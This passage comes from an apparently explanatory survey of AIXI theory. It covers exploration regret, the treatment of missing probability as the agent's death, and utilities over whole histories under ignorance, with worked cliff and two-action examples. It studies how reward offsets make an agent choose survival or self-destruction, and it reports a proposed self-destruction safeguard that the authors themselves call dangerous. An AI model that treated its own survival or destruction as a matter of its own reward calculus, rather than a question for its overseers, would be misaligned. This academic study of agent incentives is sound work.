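A rough calculation explains the cube root. Suppose the agent cares about N = 1/(1−γ) steps and uses k of them for experiments. Its estimates of the reward have errors of about 1/√k, so it loses about N/√k by acting on them. Including the reward given up during the experiments, the total loss is about k + N/√k. This is smallest when k is on the order of N^(2/3), which makes the loss per step about N^(−1/3). For N = one million, the agent experiments for about 10,000 steps and loses about 0.01 per step, ignoring constants and logarithms. If it saw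 the reward at every step, the loss per step would be about N^(−1/2), or 0.001, because it could learn without giving up reward for experiments.

The formula leaves out a term that shrinks like a square root and depends on how complex the possible transition rules are. Kosoy warns that this term may matter in practice, because realistic models can have an enormous number of states.

Excluding traps is a serious restriction, because it normally excludes the agent's own death. The definition of instrumental states is also a problem, because if the agent receives the same special observation forever after its death, all deaths are the same instrumental state and get the same reward. A robot bodyguard could not prefer a death that saves its client to one that doesn't. Kosoy suggests combining instrumental rewards with a mentor, who could show the agent when to sacrifice itself, but leaves the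 proof to future work.

### Missing probability as death

Because some programs stop, AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the probability that the agent dies. The agent acts only after receiving a percept, so if no percept arrives, it never acts again. They prove that every policy keeps its value if the missing probability is assigned to an added state that the agent can't leave and where the reward is always 0.

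Death therefore has a reward of 0, even though nobody chose that number. Suppose an agent knows that staying on a cliff gives it a reward of 0.8 at every step and that jumping off means death. Staying has value 0.8 and jumping has value 0, so it stays. If we subtract 1 from every reward, so that rewards lie between −1 and 0, staying has value −0.2 and jumping still has value 0, so the agent jumps.

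If the probabilities sum to 1, subtracting a constant from every reward lowers the value of every policy equally and changes no decision. In the cliff example, the subtraction lowers only the value of staying, because the agent receives no rewards after it dies. If death were an explicit state, the designer could subtract 1 from its reward too, and the agent would compare −0.2 with −1 and stay.

Martin and colleagues suggest that this effect might serve as a safeguard, since an agent that receives only negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They add that such an agent would itself be dangerous.

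Survival also distorts what AIXI learns about its chance of dying. Each risky environment has a safe version, which rescales the percept probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the two versions start with equal weights, and the risky one is the true environment and kills the agent with probability 10% at each step. Each percept the agent receives multiplies the odds of the risky version by 0.9. After 50 steps, the odds are about 200 to 1 in favour of the safe version, although the next step is as dangerous as the first. Only the agent's death would move the odds the other way, and the agent can't experience that. Martin and colleagues prove that, as AIXI survives, its estimate of the risk along its own path tends to zero.

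Its beliefs about other paths can be different. If the agent always stays on the cliff, it receives the same percepts whether jumping is fatal or harmless, so the weights of the two versions don't change. As with the untried lever, the agent's belief about jumping still comes from its prior.

### Utilities over whole histories

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, December 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to general utility functions, so percepts no longer need to contain a reward. The designer chooses a function u that assigns a utility to each complete history, and the agent maximizes the expected value of u under the universal mixture. The usual sum of discounted rewards is one such function, and the information-seeking agents described earlier correspond to others.

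When the utility function u is fixed, the agent knows how good each history is and is uncertain only about which one will occur. It no longer needs a prior over rewards, but the designer has to specify all of u.

Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and 0 if it never does. Waiting one more step before pressing always gives slightly more, but waiting forever gives 0. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, so that what happens very late can change the utility only slightly. They prove that an optimal policy then exists.

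A history that breaks off also needs a utility. If missing probability means death, the designer can assign a utility to every finite history and need not treat death as an endless series of zero rewards. But missing probability may instead mean that some programs have failed to predict what comes next, in which case the history continues and the agent is completely ignorant of how. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death.

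Under ignorance, a policy's value is its lowest expected utility over all ways of distributing the missing probability among the possible continuations. This value is a *Choquet integral*. If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation gives reward 0 forever, so the value is the same as when the missing probability is treated as death with reward 0.

### How the choice of zero changes the action

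The two interpretations can favour different actions. In an example from the same paper, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50% chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ.

Always taking action 1 has a value of ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. An agent that always takes action 2 receives the reward at step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ. If a broken-off history means death, the value is

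2 · (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = ⅔,

so action 1 is better. If it means ignorance, the history continues, and the worst possible reward is 1, because the only rewards are 1 and 2. The missing probability at step t is 1 − 2⁻ᵗ, so this adds

½ · ½ + ¼ · ¾ + ⅛ · ⅞ + … = ⅔.

The value of always taking action 2 rises to 4/3, and the agent now prefers it.

Moving the zero can also change the choice. If one subtracts 1 from both rewards, action 1 gives 0 and action 2 gives 1:

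| Rewards | Interpretation | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Death | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | Ignorance | 1 | 4/3 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | Death | 0 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | Ignorance | 0 | 1/3 | 2 |

Under the death interpretation, the subtraction reverses the agent's preference. A safe life with a reward of 0 per step is now worth no more than death, so the agent has nothing to lose by taking the risk. Under the ignorance interpretation, action 2 stays ahead by 1/3, because the subtraction lowers the worst possible reward by the same amount as the others.

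The ignorance interpretation is instead sensitive to which rewards count as possible. Suppose the designer keeps the rewards 1 and 2 but adds 0 to the possible rewards, although neither action ever gives it. The worst continuation then gives reward 0 forever, the value of always taking action 2 falls back to 2/3, and the agent prefers action 1 again.

A technical advantage of the worst-case rule is that a program can approximate the best attainable value from below if the utility function is continuous, never negative and can itself be approximated from below. Under the death interpretation, this generally fails when rewards can be negative. The advantage doesn't directly improve on Leike's result that ε-optimal versions of AIXI are limit computable.

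Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone is no reason to expect the worst, and they mention Solomonoff's normalization as an alternative. In the example, normalization removes the risk and gives always taking action 2 a value of 2. If the missing probability did represent death, an agent that used normalization would keep choosing an action that kills it half the time.
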